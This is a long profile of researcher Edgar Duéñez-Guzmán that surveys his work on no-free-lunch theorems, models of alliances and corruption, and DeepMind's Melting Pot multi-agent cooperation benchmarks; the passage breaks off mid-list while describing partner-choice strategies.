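# Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán: from the evolution of cooperation to multi-agent research at Google DeepMind

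## Education and career, from mathematics in Mexico to Google DeepMind

Edgar A. Duéñez-Guzmán is a mathematician and computer scientist from Mexico who studies how cooperation can arise among self-interested individuals. He first studied this in simulated primates and models based on social insects, and later in computer programs that learn, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

The question of why selfish individuals cooperate comes from evolutionary biology. Natural selection favours traits that help an individual leave more offspring, whether or not they help the group, yet ants, apes and people cooperate. A similar problem arises with AI agents that learn from reward. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned an agent the most reward, and when several agents share a road or a market, the behaviour that earns one of them the most may reduce the rewards of all the others. So studying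 when selfish animals come to cooperate is a reasonable way to look for conditions under which learning agents might.

### Social dilemmas and learning agents

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual is tempted to act in a way that leaves the group worse off. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (act for mutual benefit) or defect (take advantage of those who do). A payoff matrix is a table giving what each strategy earns against each other strategy. With typical numbers, one player's points look like this:

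| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is better either way. If both players see this and defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call the payoffs R (both cooperate, here 3), S (cooperating alone, 0), T (defecting alone, 5) and P (both defect, 1), and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Swapping the values of T and R turns it into a Stag Hunt, where players no longer gain by betraying a cooperator but still earn less by cooperating with a defector than by defecting.

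In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The reward is just a number. *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues, 2025) compares it to utility in economics or the score in a game. Suppose an agent plays the game above with a partner who cooperates half the time. It earns an average of 1.5 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it learns to defect.

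In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once and their actions affect one another's rewards. Once one agent stops cooperating, its partner learns from the same payoffs to stop too. Each then earns 1 point a round, and neither can earn more if it alone resumes cooperating, because cooperating with a defector earns 0.

Researchers could study all this with the table and some algebra, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give two reasons for also using learning agents. First, the agents can act in an environment with space and time, where cooperating takes a long series of movements rather than the choice of a row in a table. Second, the agents' decisions are affected by limits on their learning and information processing, whereas many game-theoretic models assume that everyone plays optimally. However, a result may depend on details of one environment, so the same paper also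 supports its simulation with a separate set of equations.

### Mexico and Tennessee

Duéñez-Guzmán grew up in Mexico. In DeepMind's *Realising scientists are the real superheroes* (2022), an interview-style staff profile, he recalls that he loved computers as a child but did not think a computer science degree was feasible there, so he chose mathematics as a foundation for computing. He had competed in the Mathematical Olympiad throughout high school, according to *Edgar Duenez*, a short biography from Lathisms, a group that promotes Hispanic and Latin American mathematicians. He took his degree at the Centre for Mathematical Research, with a thesis in game theory. While there, he coached younger contestants in mathematics and informatics and helped build a training programme that took his team from seventh place to first in national competitions.

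He then went to the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, for a doctorate in computer science with Michael D. Vose, who worked on the theory of search algorithms, and Sergey Gavrilets, who models evolution. He completed his dissertation, *Biological Simulations and Biologically Inspired Adaptive Systems* (Duenez-Guzman, 2009), in December 2009. It reflects both men's interests. By his own estimate, half of it was biological simulation, and he says writing the simulations made him fall in love with biology.

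The best known of these simulations concerns alliances among primates. Another tested whether the butterfly *Heliconius heurippa* could have arisen as a hybrid of two other species. The program tracked each butterfly's genes and position under the ecological pressures that biologists had observed. The hybrid species emerged but coexisted with its parent species only for a time, so the model explains the hybrid's origin better than its survival. For a third project, on how *Anolis* lizards split into many species, he cut the running time by several orders of magnitude by writing a faster numerical integration routine and a parallel version of the program for Kraken, a Cray supercomputer.

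### What a benchmark can prove

His work with Vose was purely theoretical. It concerned black-box search, which looks for good inputs to a function using only the values returned for inputs already tried. Genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate candidate solutions, are one example.

The original no-free-lunch theorem states that any two deterministic black-box methods that never try the same point twice perform equally well on average over all possible functions on a given search space. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) explains that each method therefore only matches random search on average. A method loses on some functions whatever it gains on others.

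The theorem does not require a set of all possible functions. In *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009) give the condition, which is roughly that all algorithms perform equally well on a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which input gets which value, for any function in the set, produces a function that is also in the set.

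For example, suppose one of three boxes holds a prize, and a search method is an order in which to open them. If the set of problems includes all three possible locations of the prize, it is closed under permutation, and every order takes two openings on average. If the set leaves out the problem with the prize in box 3, the order 1, 2, 3 takes 1.5 openings on average, while 3, 1, 2 takes 2.5.

Engineers are nearly always in this reduced situation, because they compare methods on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test problems that nobody chooses for being closed under permutation. In *No Free Lunch and Benchmarks*, Duéñez-Guzmán and Vose (2013) extended the theory to cover that case. Their tools apply when the functions come from an arbitrary benchmark, when only certain algorithms are compared, when the search must stop after a limited number of steps, or when the measure of performance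 is already fixed.

On the reduced set, opening the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3 still takes 1.5 openings on average, but the order 3, 1, 2 does worse. Two methods can therefore perform equally well on a benchmark where a third does worse than both, so whether a no-free-lunch result holds depends on which algorithms are compared. The dissertation had already characterised the sets of functions on which particular algorithms tie, and had proved versions of the theorem for algorithms that make random choices.

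Benchmarks are still useful, since a method that wins on a benchmark does perform better on those problems. But to claim that the method is better in general, one needs some further reason to think that other problems resemble the ones in the benchmark.

### Harvard, Leuven and the robot ants

After Tennessee he held two postdoctoral posts, first with David Haig in Harvard's department of organismic and evolutionary biology and then with Tom Wenseleers at the University of Leuven in Belgium. Lathisms lists several projects from these years. He found a new way to model social evolution by applying Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different lengths, to populations spread across space. He also modelled cooperation in disease-causing bacteria and used games inspired by social insects to study corruption and mutual policing.

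The work on robot swarms was part of the Leuven collaboration. In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (2015), Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues asked how a division of labour could evolve, given that it requires several complicated behaviours to appear together. Duéñez-Guzmán was the third of five authors, and a *Correction* (2016) to the paper's funding note lists a Leuven grant in his name.

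The researchers based the experiment on leafcutter ants, some of which climb a tree, cut pieces of leaf and drop them, while others collect the pieces from the ground and carry them to the nest. They replaced the tree with a slope and the leaves with cylinders in a physics simulator. A robot moved at 0.15 metres per second on the flat but at no more than a tenth of that speed uphill. A cylinder dropped on the slope slid down at 1 metre per second, faster than any robot could carry it. A "dropper" that stayed at the top therefore avoided a slow climb for each item, and a "collector" at the bottom never had to climb.

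In one set of experiments, the robots came with ready-made behaviours: dropper, collector and a generalist that did the whole job alone. The team tried every possible mix in groups of four and counted the items that reached the nest. Splitting the job helped where the landscape could reduce the robots' travel, as the slope did.

In the harder set, the robots could only move towards or away from a light, wander at random, and pick up or drop an item. An evolutionary algorithm combined these abilities into rules, mutated and recombined the rules, and kept the ones whose groups scored best. Each of the 22 runs lasted 2,000 generations, with 100 groups of four robots. Specialisation evolved here too, although the program had no instructions for dividing the task. It evolved much more easily when the ready-made behaviours were available, which led Ferrante and colleagues to suggest that divisions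 of labour in nature may also have evolved from existing parts.

Unlike the subjects of his other models, the robots in each group all ran the same evolved program, and selection acted on the group's total. No robot could do better by exploiting its teammates, so the robots faced a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma. The paper describes teams of identical members with group-level selection as the most efficient way to evolve coordinated behaviour, but notes that most insect societies are not like that.

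### Google Search, WaveNet and DeepMind

He moved from academia to Google, where he worked on Search and, as he puts it, learned to handle computation on a massive scale. Lathisms described him at the time as a senior software engineer leading a team that built large machine learning systems for the web. He developed faster algorithms for retrieving entries from the search index, the stored catalogue where a search engine looks up its results. He also developed machine learning methods to predict how useful an image would be.

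By the mid-2010s he had followed AI for more than a decade, and he knew of DeepMind before Google bought it. He wanted to join, but he lived in California and DeepMind was hiring only in London. When it opened a California office, he applied at once and joined its first cohort. He eventually moved to London to do research full time.

At some point he worked on WaveNet, DeepMind's system for generating speech, which he calls the new voice of the Google Assistant. He told DeepMind that it was "cool" to work on something billions of people use, but that the next step, using the technology to give people with degenerative disorders such as ALS their own voices back, was better. He does not say in that account which parts of WaveNet he built.

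He describes his research as combining the game theory he learned in Mexico, the evolution of social behaviour he studied during his doctorate and postdoctoral years, and the large-scale computation he learned at Google. He also says he proposed a research programme on how discrimination might arise from stereotyping and recruited colleagues from psychology, ethics, neuroscience and machine learning to work on it.

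### Collaborators and present position

Vose shaped Duéñez-Guzmán's early work on search theory, and Gavrilets shaped his early work on alliances. Suzanne Sadedin has worked with him in both halves of his career, co-writing the model of corruption and the 2025 discrimination study.

At DeepMind his most consistent collaborator has been Joel Leibo, who studies social behaviour with multi-agent reinforcement learning. Leibo and Duéñez-Guzmán were the first and second of ten authors on the 2021 paper that introduced Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that must deal with strangers. Researchers still refer to it, for example in *When Cooperation Must Change* (2026), which is about getting agents to unlearn strategies. Raphael Köster, another Melting Pot co-author, led a 2025 study with Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, which examines group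 bias in agents that start with no social knowledge.

Alexander Vezhnevets worked on Melting Pot and on the discrimination study. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) cites two other papers that Vezhnevets, Leibo and Duéñez-Guzmán wrote with others. One presents Concordia, software for simulating societies of characters that run on language models, and the other presents an agent that learns social norms by watching which behaviour others punish.

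His most recent confirmed affiliation is Google DeepMind in London, listed on the discrimination and group-bias papers, which were both published on the same day in June 2025. This may be slightly out of date, since the discrimination paper's references carry access dates from May 2024. He is not an author of two other recent statements of the Leibo group's ideas, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, May 2025) and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, March 2026). His absence from their author lists is weak evidence about where he works, but it means neither paper can be taken as a statement of his views. DeepMind described him in August 2022 as a research engineer on its Multi-Agent Research team. The 2025 papers give no job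 titles, so whether he still holds that position is unconfirmed.

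## Models of alliances, punishment and corruption

Between 2008 and 2012, at Tennessee and then at Harvard and Leuven, Duéñez-Guzmán co-wrote three models of how selfish individuals might restrain one another. One is about weak animals that gang up on strong ones. The other two are about punishment, and the later one overturns the advice he and a colleague had drawn from the earlier one.

### Alliances among unequal fighters

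Great apes live in hierarchies, while most known hunter-gatherer societies are egalitarian. Some researchers think the shift from hierarchy to egalitarianism happened quickly, in an "egalitarian revolution". In *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (2008), Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose built a simulation to see whether competition between individuals could produce such a change.

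The program gives each individual a random fighting strength between 0 and 10, and an affinity towards every other individual, which starts at zero. Fights break out between random pairs. In the default settings, each bystander has a 50% chance of noticing. A bystander who notices considers helping one of the two fighters, picked at random. The chance of helping is close to 0% when the bystander's affinity towards that fighter is very negative, 5% when it is zero, and close to 100% when it is very positive. A bystander who decides against helping the first fighter considers the other in the same way. At the start, when every affinity is zero, a bystander who notices a fight joins it just under 10% of the time.

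After the fight, winners' affinities for each other go up by 1, losers' for each other go up by 0.5, and those between opponents go down by 0.5. All affinities also decay towards zero, so the effect of past fights gradually fades. The paper compares this updating to reinforcement learning. Individuals become more likely to help those they have won beside, without working out what an alliance would be worth.

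A coalition's strength is its members' average strength times the square of their number, so three fighters of strength 3 have a total strength of 3 × 3² = 27. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength, so the three beat a lone fighter of strength 10 with probability 27/37, or 73%. If strengths simply added up, the three would have a total strength of 9 and would lose slightly more often than they won. The squaring comes from the Lanchester–Osipov law in the theory of warfare, and it makes a coalition's size matter more than its members' individual strength.

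Affinity leads to help, help leads to shared wins, and shared wins raise affinity further. Affinities keep growing if this loop builds them up faster than they fade; otherwise, no alliances form. Gavrilets and colleagues found a sudden jump from no alliances to at least one very strong alliance whose members always supported each other. They could trigger the jump by enlarging the group, making bystanders more likely to notice or join fights, making help rise more steeply with affinity, or slowing the decay of affinities.

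Such an alliance doesn't have to include everyone. Its members do about equally well whatever their individual strength, but members of different alliances can fare very differently, so the group as a whole may remain unequal.

Alliances that covered the whole group appeared when Gavrilets and colleagues added births, deaths and cultural inheritance. Each newborn replaced a random individual and inherited some fraction of the affinities of a parent or role model. Without inheritance, a few alliances persisted side by side, much as biologists have observed in some chimpanzees and dolphins. When inheritance was complete and affinities decayed more slowly, one alliance absorbed the whole group within several generations. Bigger alliances won more fights, so their members had more offspring or imitators, who joined the same alliance and made it even bigger.

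In some runs the group-wide alliance soon broke up through fights among its members, and the cycle began again. The alliance was more stable while at least one outsider remained, because victories over outsiders strengthened the bonds between its members.

The authors suggest that better memory, more awareness of others' quarrels and more skill at recruiting help could have pushed early humans past the threshold. They call it an open empirical question whether apes and humans fall on opposite sides of it. They also speculate that hierarchy returned with the first states because weapons and wealth made individuals so unequal that numbers mattered less. In the example above, a lone fighter whose weapons raised his strength from 10 to 100 would beat the three 79% of the time, even if the square law still held.

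*The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) later reached a similar result with a different model. It simulated 15 individuals who want to dominate and resent being dominated. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' scores times a "gossip factor", representing how well language lets them organise. As this factor rose past about 0.15, control began to switch from a single dominant individual to a coalition of all 15. At higher values, the coalition stayed in control permanently.

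Calmettes and Weiss object that the 2008 model assigns affinities at random and doesn't link them explicitly to language. The point about language is fair, but the affinities aren't random, since they start at zero and change with each individual's history of fights. Both models produce the sudden shift, and the 2017 model has no square law, which suggests that the shift doesn't depend on that law. The agreement is weaker evidence about prehistory, because both models assume that a large enough coalition can overpower the strongest individual.

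Neither model deals fully with free-riding, where individuals enjoy a coalition's protection but leave the fighting to others. In the 2008 model, individuals lose nothing directly by joining a fight. Calmettes and Weiss added a random "laziness" factor that could reduce a coalition's power anywhere from its full value to zero, and the shift still occurred. However, the coalition that took over always had more than 95% of its full power, and therefore almost no free-riders, so the result doesn't show that a coalition can survive with many of them.

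### The corruption game

Punishment is one way to deter free-riding, but punishing takes effort and risks retaliation. Someone who cooperates and leaves the punishing to others therefore does better than someone who cooperates and punishes. Wilkins (2011) points out in *Egypt Week* that punishing people who fail to punish leads to an infinite regress, because anyone who doesn't punish them would have to be punished too.

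Many models assume that anyone who punishes also cooperates. Francisco Úbeda, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Tennessee, and Duéñez-Guzmán dropped that assumption in *Power and Corruption*, which appeared online in 2010 and in print in 2011. In their model, punishers could also defect, and could get a lighter penalty than ordinary defectors when caught. The review *Punishment* cites an experiment in which free-riders in a one-shot game about contributing to a common fund punished others just as much as cooperators did, which supports letting punishers defect.

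Corrupt punishers have a reason to punish others. Punishing reduces their own payoff, but they gain by defecting against people who cooperate because they fear punishment, and they lose little when someone punishes them. In *Researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society* (2010), a University of Tennessee press release, Úbeda describes the lighter penalty as compensation for enforcing the law. Something similar may happen in the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, where queens and defectors do most of the punishing.

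The arrangement only works if the punishers' privilege is modest. In the summary by Wilkins, a friend and colleague of Úbeda, honest civilians and corrupt enforcers coexist when the imbalance of power is small, but when it is large the corrupt enforcers take over the population and cooperation collapses.

Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded that economic policy could "use corruption to the advantage of a society" and that the penalty for punishers should always be lower than the penalty for everyone else.

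### Punishment without corruption

Two years later, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) argued against that conclusion in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*. They noted that if the corruption game described human societies well, corrupt societies should be more cooperative and better off. Studies of real societies instead link corruption to more crime, less trust and less investment. The game also fails to explain *Diacamma* ants, whose workers attack nestmates that develop ovaries even though few of the attackers are defectors themselves.

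They kept the game but added a small payment *e*, which cooperators who don't punish make to those who do. In humans it could be the extra status that people gain by showing anger at injustice, or it could be a tax. There are four strategies: cooperators, defectors, cooperative punishers and corrupt punishers, who defect but also punish other defectors. In the payoff matrix, the rows are the player's strategy and the columns the partner's:

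| | Cooperator | Defector | Cooperative punisher | Corrupt punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | *r* | −*s* | *r* − *e* | −*s* − *e* |
| **Defector** | *t* | 0 | *t* − *p* | −*p* |
| **Cooperative punisher** | *r* + *e* | −*s* − *c* | *r* | −*s* − *c* |
| **Corrupt punisher** | *t* + *e* | −*c* | *t* − *q* | −*q* − *c* |

*r* and *t* are the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs R (for mutual cooperation) and T (for defecting alone), and *s* is the loss from cooperating alone. Punishing someone reduces the punisher's payoff by *c*. The penalty is *p* for an ordinary defector and *q* for a corrupt punisher, so punishers have a privilege when *q* is less than *p*. Setting *e* to zero recovers the case of the corruption game where punishing either kind of defector reduces the punisher's payoff by the same amount.

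The population changes according to replicator dynamics, an equation under which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ* [(*A***x**)*ᵢ* − **x**ᵀ*A***x**]

*A* is the payoff matrix, *xᵢ* is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, **x** is the list of all four shares, and *t* is time. The first term in the brackets is the average payoff to strategy *i* against the current population, and the second is the average payoff across the whole population. If 10% of the population uses a strategy that earns 0.5 more than average, its share grows by 0.05 per unit of time. The equation can represent successful animals leaving more offspring or people copying those who do well.

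A state is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Universal defection is always stable. In a second state, which Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin call corruption, those who punish defectors also defect, and the population may also include some cooperators. A third, righteousness, consists of cooperative punishers, sometimes with a few corrupt ones.

Corruption is stable when *p* > *q* + *c*, because ordinary defectors then lose more than corrupt punishers and can't spread. A corrupt punisher who meets another loses *q* from being punished and *c* from punishing in return, while an ordinary defector who meets a corrupt punisher loses *p*. Righteousness is stable when both *p* and *q* are greater than *t* − *r*, the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator. It also survives in a narrow range where *q* is just below that value.

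The paper's simulations use *t* = 4, *r* = 2, *s* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.01, so *t* − *r* is 2. With the penalty for ordinary defectors fixed at *p* = 5, the conditions give:

| Penalty *q* for corrupt punishers | Is 5 > *q* + 0.2? | Are 5 and *q* both above 2? | Stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Defection, corruption |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Defection, corruption, righteousness |
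| 5 | No | Yes | Defection, righteousness |

The matrix gives the same result for righteousness. In a population of cooperative punishers, everyone earns 2, and a lone corrupt punisher earns 4 − *q*. Corruption therefore spreads when *q* = 1, since the corrupt punisher earns 3, but not when *q* = 3 or *q* = 5, since it then earns 1 or −1.

It also shows why the earlier paper favoured a modest privilege. The corrupt state settles where cooperators and corrupt punishers earn the same. At *q* = 1, that state has about 9% cooperators and 91% corrupt punishers, and the average payoff is −0.75, which is worse than the 0 from universal defection. At *q* = 3, about 52% are cooperators and the average payoff is 0.56. So some corruption can be better than universal defection, as the 2011 paper found, but everyone gets 2 under righteousness.

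The two papers give opposite advice about *q* = 5 because of the payment *e*, even though it is only 0.01. Without the payment, cooperators and cooperative punishers earn the same when nobody defects, so nothing keeps the punishers common. Equal penalties then remove the corrupt punishers without establishing a stable alternative. With the payment, cooperative punishers earn slightly more, but on these numbers the advantage disappears once about 5% of the population defects, because punishing costs 20 times as much as the payment brings in. The payment is enough to keep cooperative punishers common in a righteous population only because there is hardly anyone to punish.

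### How a corrupt society might reform

To see which state a population would reach, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin ran simulations with *p* and *q* between 1 and 10. Populations that started near universal cooperation without punishment ended in defection or corruption, never in righteousness. When almost everyone started as a corrupt punisher, up to 80% of runs reached righteousness. The share was highest when the two penalties were about equal, and it grew as both became harsher. Corruption isn't stable under equal penalties, so the rest of those runs, at least a fifth, ended with everyone defecting.

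The paper presents this as a route from corruption to righteousness, but the 80% figure is weaker support than it looks. For every penalty simulated, the corrupt state settles at a mix of corrupt punishers and cooperators. The runs instead started with almost only corrupt punishers, so cooperators and cooperative punishers were equally rare and could grow together.

Suppose a society has settled at the *q* = 3 mix, with about half cooperators and very few cooperative punishers, and then raises *q* to 5. Cooperative punishers still earn less than plain cooperators, because there is still plenty of defection to punish. Corrupt punishers decline to about a third of the population, and ordinary defectors then earn slightly more than anyone else and begin to spread. According to the paper's equation, this reform ends in universal defection unless many cooperative punishers are already present.

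Once a population is righteous, it is much more secure. If both penalties stay above 2, small disturbances don't overturn it, even if corrupt punishers get lighter penalties than other defectors. But cooperators who skip the payment earn as much as cooperative punishers when nobody defects, so they can spread by chance. If they replace everyone who pays, the population returns to the original corruption game.

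The paper recommends strong, equal penalties. It recommends against punishing corrupt officials much more harshly than other people, because that doesn't maximize the chance of righteousness.

*Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) models a central authority that people can pay into. The authority fines anyone who does not pay, including people who cooperate and punish free-riders themselves. Others can bribe the authority to escape its fines.

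Citizens who punished others themselves made up about 93% of the population in the long run when the central fine was low, but 10% when it was high. Under high fines, the most common group was people who relied on the authority to punish, at 35%, and bribers made up 19%. Severe fines had driven out the citizens who could have punished the bribers. When Abdallah and colleagues added people who both paid the authority and punished free-riders themselves, this group made up 96% of the population even under severe fines.

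This is consistent with the 2012 result, because the harsh penalties there fall only on defectors. But it means the advice depends on who punishes whom. In the 2012 model, many individuals punish, and nobody can buy their way out of punishment.

### Paying people to punish

Experiments by Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, raise a different worry, that rewarding people for punishing others may undermine cooperation. One participant received $20 and chose whether to keep it or split it evenly with a second participant. A third could then take $5 or $10 away from the first. In some conditions the third participant earned a bonus for doing so.

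Among 950 people who made the first choice once, those facing a paid punisher shared less often than those facing no punisher. Unpaid punishers did not significantly change how often people shared. In a repeated version, paid punishers punished selfish choices more often than unpaid punishers did (72% against 51%), but they also punished fair choices more often (23% against 8%). Sharing dropped as soon as the paid punishers arrived, before they had punished anyone.

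In another experiment, Alam and Rai programmed the punisher to punish every selfish choice and no fair ones. Sharing rose over eight rounds, but people who believed the punisher was paid still shared less, and the gap did not close, so unfair punishments are not the whole explanation. Alam and Rai argue that a bonus hides the punisher's motive, so people can no longer tell whether they were punished for doing something wrong or just because the punisher wanted the money.

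These payments work differently from *e* in the 2012 model. Alam and Rai's punishers got their bonus from the experimenters, and only when they punished. In the model, cooperators pay the punishers they meet, and punishing more people brings in no more money. The model also cannot produce the effect that Alam and Rai found, because its punishers never punish cooperators and its cooperators don't respond to motives.

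In one of their experiments, which is closer to the model, punishers could take money only from people who had kept all of it, and paying punishers no longer reduced sharing. Alam and Rai's results therefore count against police bonuses tied to the number of arrests or tickets, which is their own example. The results are much less relevant to a fixed salary paid from taxes, which is closer to what Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin had in mind. All the participants were from the United States. In the main game, the person who might receive half the money had no decision to make, so it was not a social dilemma between giver and receiver. However, Alam and Rai found the same basic effect in a game where people contribute to a common fund.

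## Learning agents that must cooperate and choose partners

In 2018 Duéñez-Guzmán contributed to two DeepMind papers on changing the incentives of learning agents. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) penalised agents for earning more than others (a crude form of guilt) or less (envy). Guilt got agents to clean a river that everyone's food depended on. Envy reduced overharvesting in a shared orchard, even when only one agent in five was envious, because envious agents fined those who took too much. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) tied population size to reward, so the kinds of agent that did well on a simulated island became more numerous there. The crowding pushed agents to find strategies they otherwise missed, and they divided labour more readily than agents trained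 by self-play, the usual method of learning against copies of oneself.

### How Melting Pot tests agents

Agents that always train together can come to rely on each other's habits. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope with vehicles they haven't trained with as well as with each other. Melting Pot is a set of tests for this ability. Duéñez-Guzmán was one of the paper's four equal lead authors.

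Researchers can use any method to train a group of agents in a substrate, which is a multi-player environment with its own map, objects and rules. They then place some of the agents in scenarios, where the substrate is the same but the other players are pre-trained bots the agents have never met. The agents don't learn during the test. Their score is their average reward, excluding the bots' rewards.

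In the substrate Clean Up, seven players earn 1 point for every apple they pick. Pollution builds up in a nearby river, which slows the growth of apples and eventually stops it. Players can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do so, and each would rather pick apples while the others clean. In the main experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps. It then faced scenarios like these, which Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe:

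| Agents under test | Strangers | What works |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 bots that clean a lot, whatever others do | Picking apples and leaving the river to the bots |
| 4 | 3 bots that never clean | Cleaning together, enough to feed the free-riders too |
| 6 | 1 bot that cleans only when at least two others do | Having at least two agents clean |

An agent wastes its time if it always cleans among the four altruists, and a group that never cleans gets nothing when its visitors are free-riders. Agents can do well in every scenario only if they notice what the strangers are doing.

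Scores run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. In most scenarios, the worst is an agent that acts at random and the best is an "exploiter", trained for its own reward in the test scenario itself. These scores can sometimes be misleading. In the scenario with three free-riders, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In another substrate, Coins, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate.

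Building a new environment, or substrate, takes about as much work as writing a small computer game, but a new scenario needs only new bots, which reinforcement learning can produce. Between the 2021 and 2022 versions, the number of substrates grew from 21 to more than 50, and the number of scenarios grew from about 85 to more than 250.

### Selfish and prosocial agents

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, mostly in two versions. Selfish agents learned from their own reward, while "prosocial" agents learned from the average reward of the whole group.

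The prosocial agents did worse overall when they met strangers. In the Stag Hunt substrate, for example, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish versions but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had trained only with cooperators, so they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. The bots also tended to earn more when they played with prosocial agents, which the main score does not count.

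In the 2022 version, prosocial agents again did worse overall and better in Clean Up, but they also did best in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The algorithm that had come last in 2021 came first, which Agapiou and colleagues suspect was mainly because they had added a component that rescales rewards. The broad finding that agents need to balance their own interests against the group's therefore seems more reliable than any result about a particular game or algorithm.

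### The contest

In 2023, DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored a public contest based on four of the substrates, including Clean Up. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which Duéñez-Guzmán co-authored, reports the results. More than 600 people took part. In the final round, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios they had not seen, and eight teams beat the best of DeepMind's earlier agents.

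The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. Its designers wrote a separate set for each substrate, with a standard search algorithm for finding routes and code for telling teammates from strangers. They could watch how it performed and adjust the rules. The top two teams did very well in some substrates and badly in others, but their average scores were still the highest.

Bots that played with many of the high-scoring entries often earned little, especially when the entry used hand-written rules. In one video, two teammates kill the only bot on the map and then share the territory. The scoring didn't discourage this, because the bots' rewards didn't count. Trivedi and colleagues admit that they had not planned for hand-written entries, and they recommend ranking teams on each substrate separately and using several measures of the group's welfare.

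In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) labelled each of the contest's scenarios with the kinds of cooperation it required and used a statistical model to estimate how good each entry was at each kind. The top entries were more likely to score highly where a scenario required no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries were better cooperators. The scenarios did not always require the ability that the contest was meant to measure, which is the problem with benchmarks that Duéñez-Guzmán had studied with Vose.

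*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest in 2024 that used agents built on language models.

### Faster versions and partial sharing

Melting Pot also takes a lot of computation to run. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) complain that training in it takes either more than 1,000 processors or a great deal of time, and that the code for DeepMind's own agents is not public. They rebuilt nine environments, most of them based on Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of Coins took less than 3 hours in their version, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in the original on the same hardware, depending on the training software.

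With the faster version, the researchers could vary how much each agent cared about the others' rewards. In Clean Up, the group got no reward when agents cared only about their own. It got about 970 when they valued everyone's reward equally, but 1,780 when they valued another agent's reward half as much as their own. Valuing all rewards equally makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions led to reward, and it lets an idle agent benefit from the others' work.

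In all nine environments, full sharing still beat pure selfishness, whereas prosocial agents had done worse overall in Melting Pot. The two results are compatible because SocialJax includes only social dilemmas, and Guo and colleagues measured groups that had trained together, so no stranger could exploit a fully cooperative agent.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses three Melting Pot substrates to estimate the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while the group still cooperates fully. In one of them, Commons Harvest, a patch of apples never regrows once an agent picks its last apple. Without reward sharing, groups of two to four agents preserved the apples in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven, where each agent bears less of the damage it does, stripped the patches bare.

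Much of this criticism and repair comes from inside the project, since Leibo co-authored the 2025 papers by Tešić, Guo and Willis.

### A model of partner choice

In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021), Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues studied what happens when agents choosing partners among strangers can see each stranger's colour but not how it will behave. Statistical discrimination means choosing partners by a visible trait that correlates with the quality one wants, rather than by the quality itself. An employer does this when judging applicants by their group because good workers are hard to recognise in advance. It differs from "taste-based" discrimination, where the employer simply prefers one group.

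Duéñez-Guzmán was the first of twelve authors, who included Leibo and Sadedin. They began with a mathematical model in which individuals look each other over, pair up, play a Stag Hunt and collect their payoffs, round after round. The paper uses these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 1 | 1 |

As in any Stag Hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will. If a partner cooperates with probability *ρ*, cooperating earns 3*ρ* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *ρ* is above one third. The researchers preferred this game to the Prisoner's Dilemma because they wanted to study how agents choose partners when cooperation is already common, not how cooperation gets started.

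They compared four strategies, all of which cooperate:

- An unconditional chooser picks partners of one colour and never leaves a defector.
- A reciprocator also picks by colour, but leaves anyone who defects and tries someone else of that colour.
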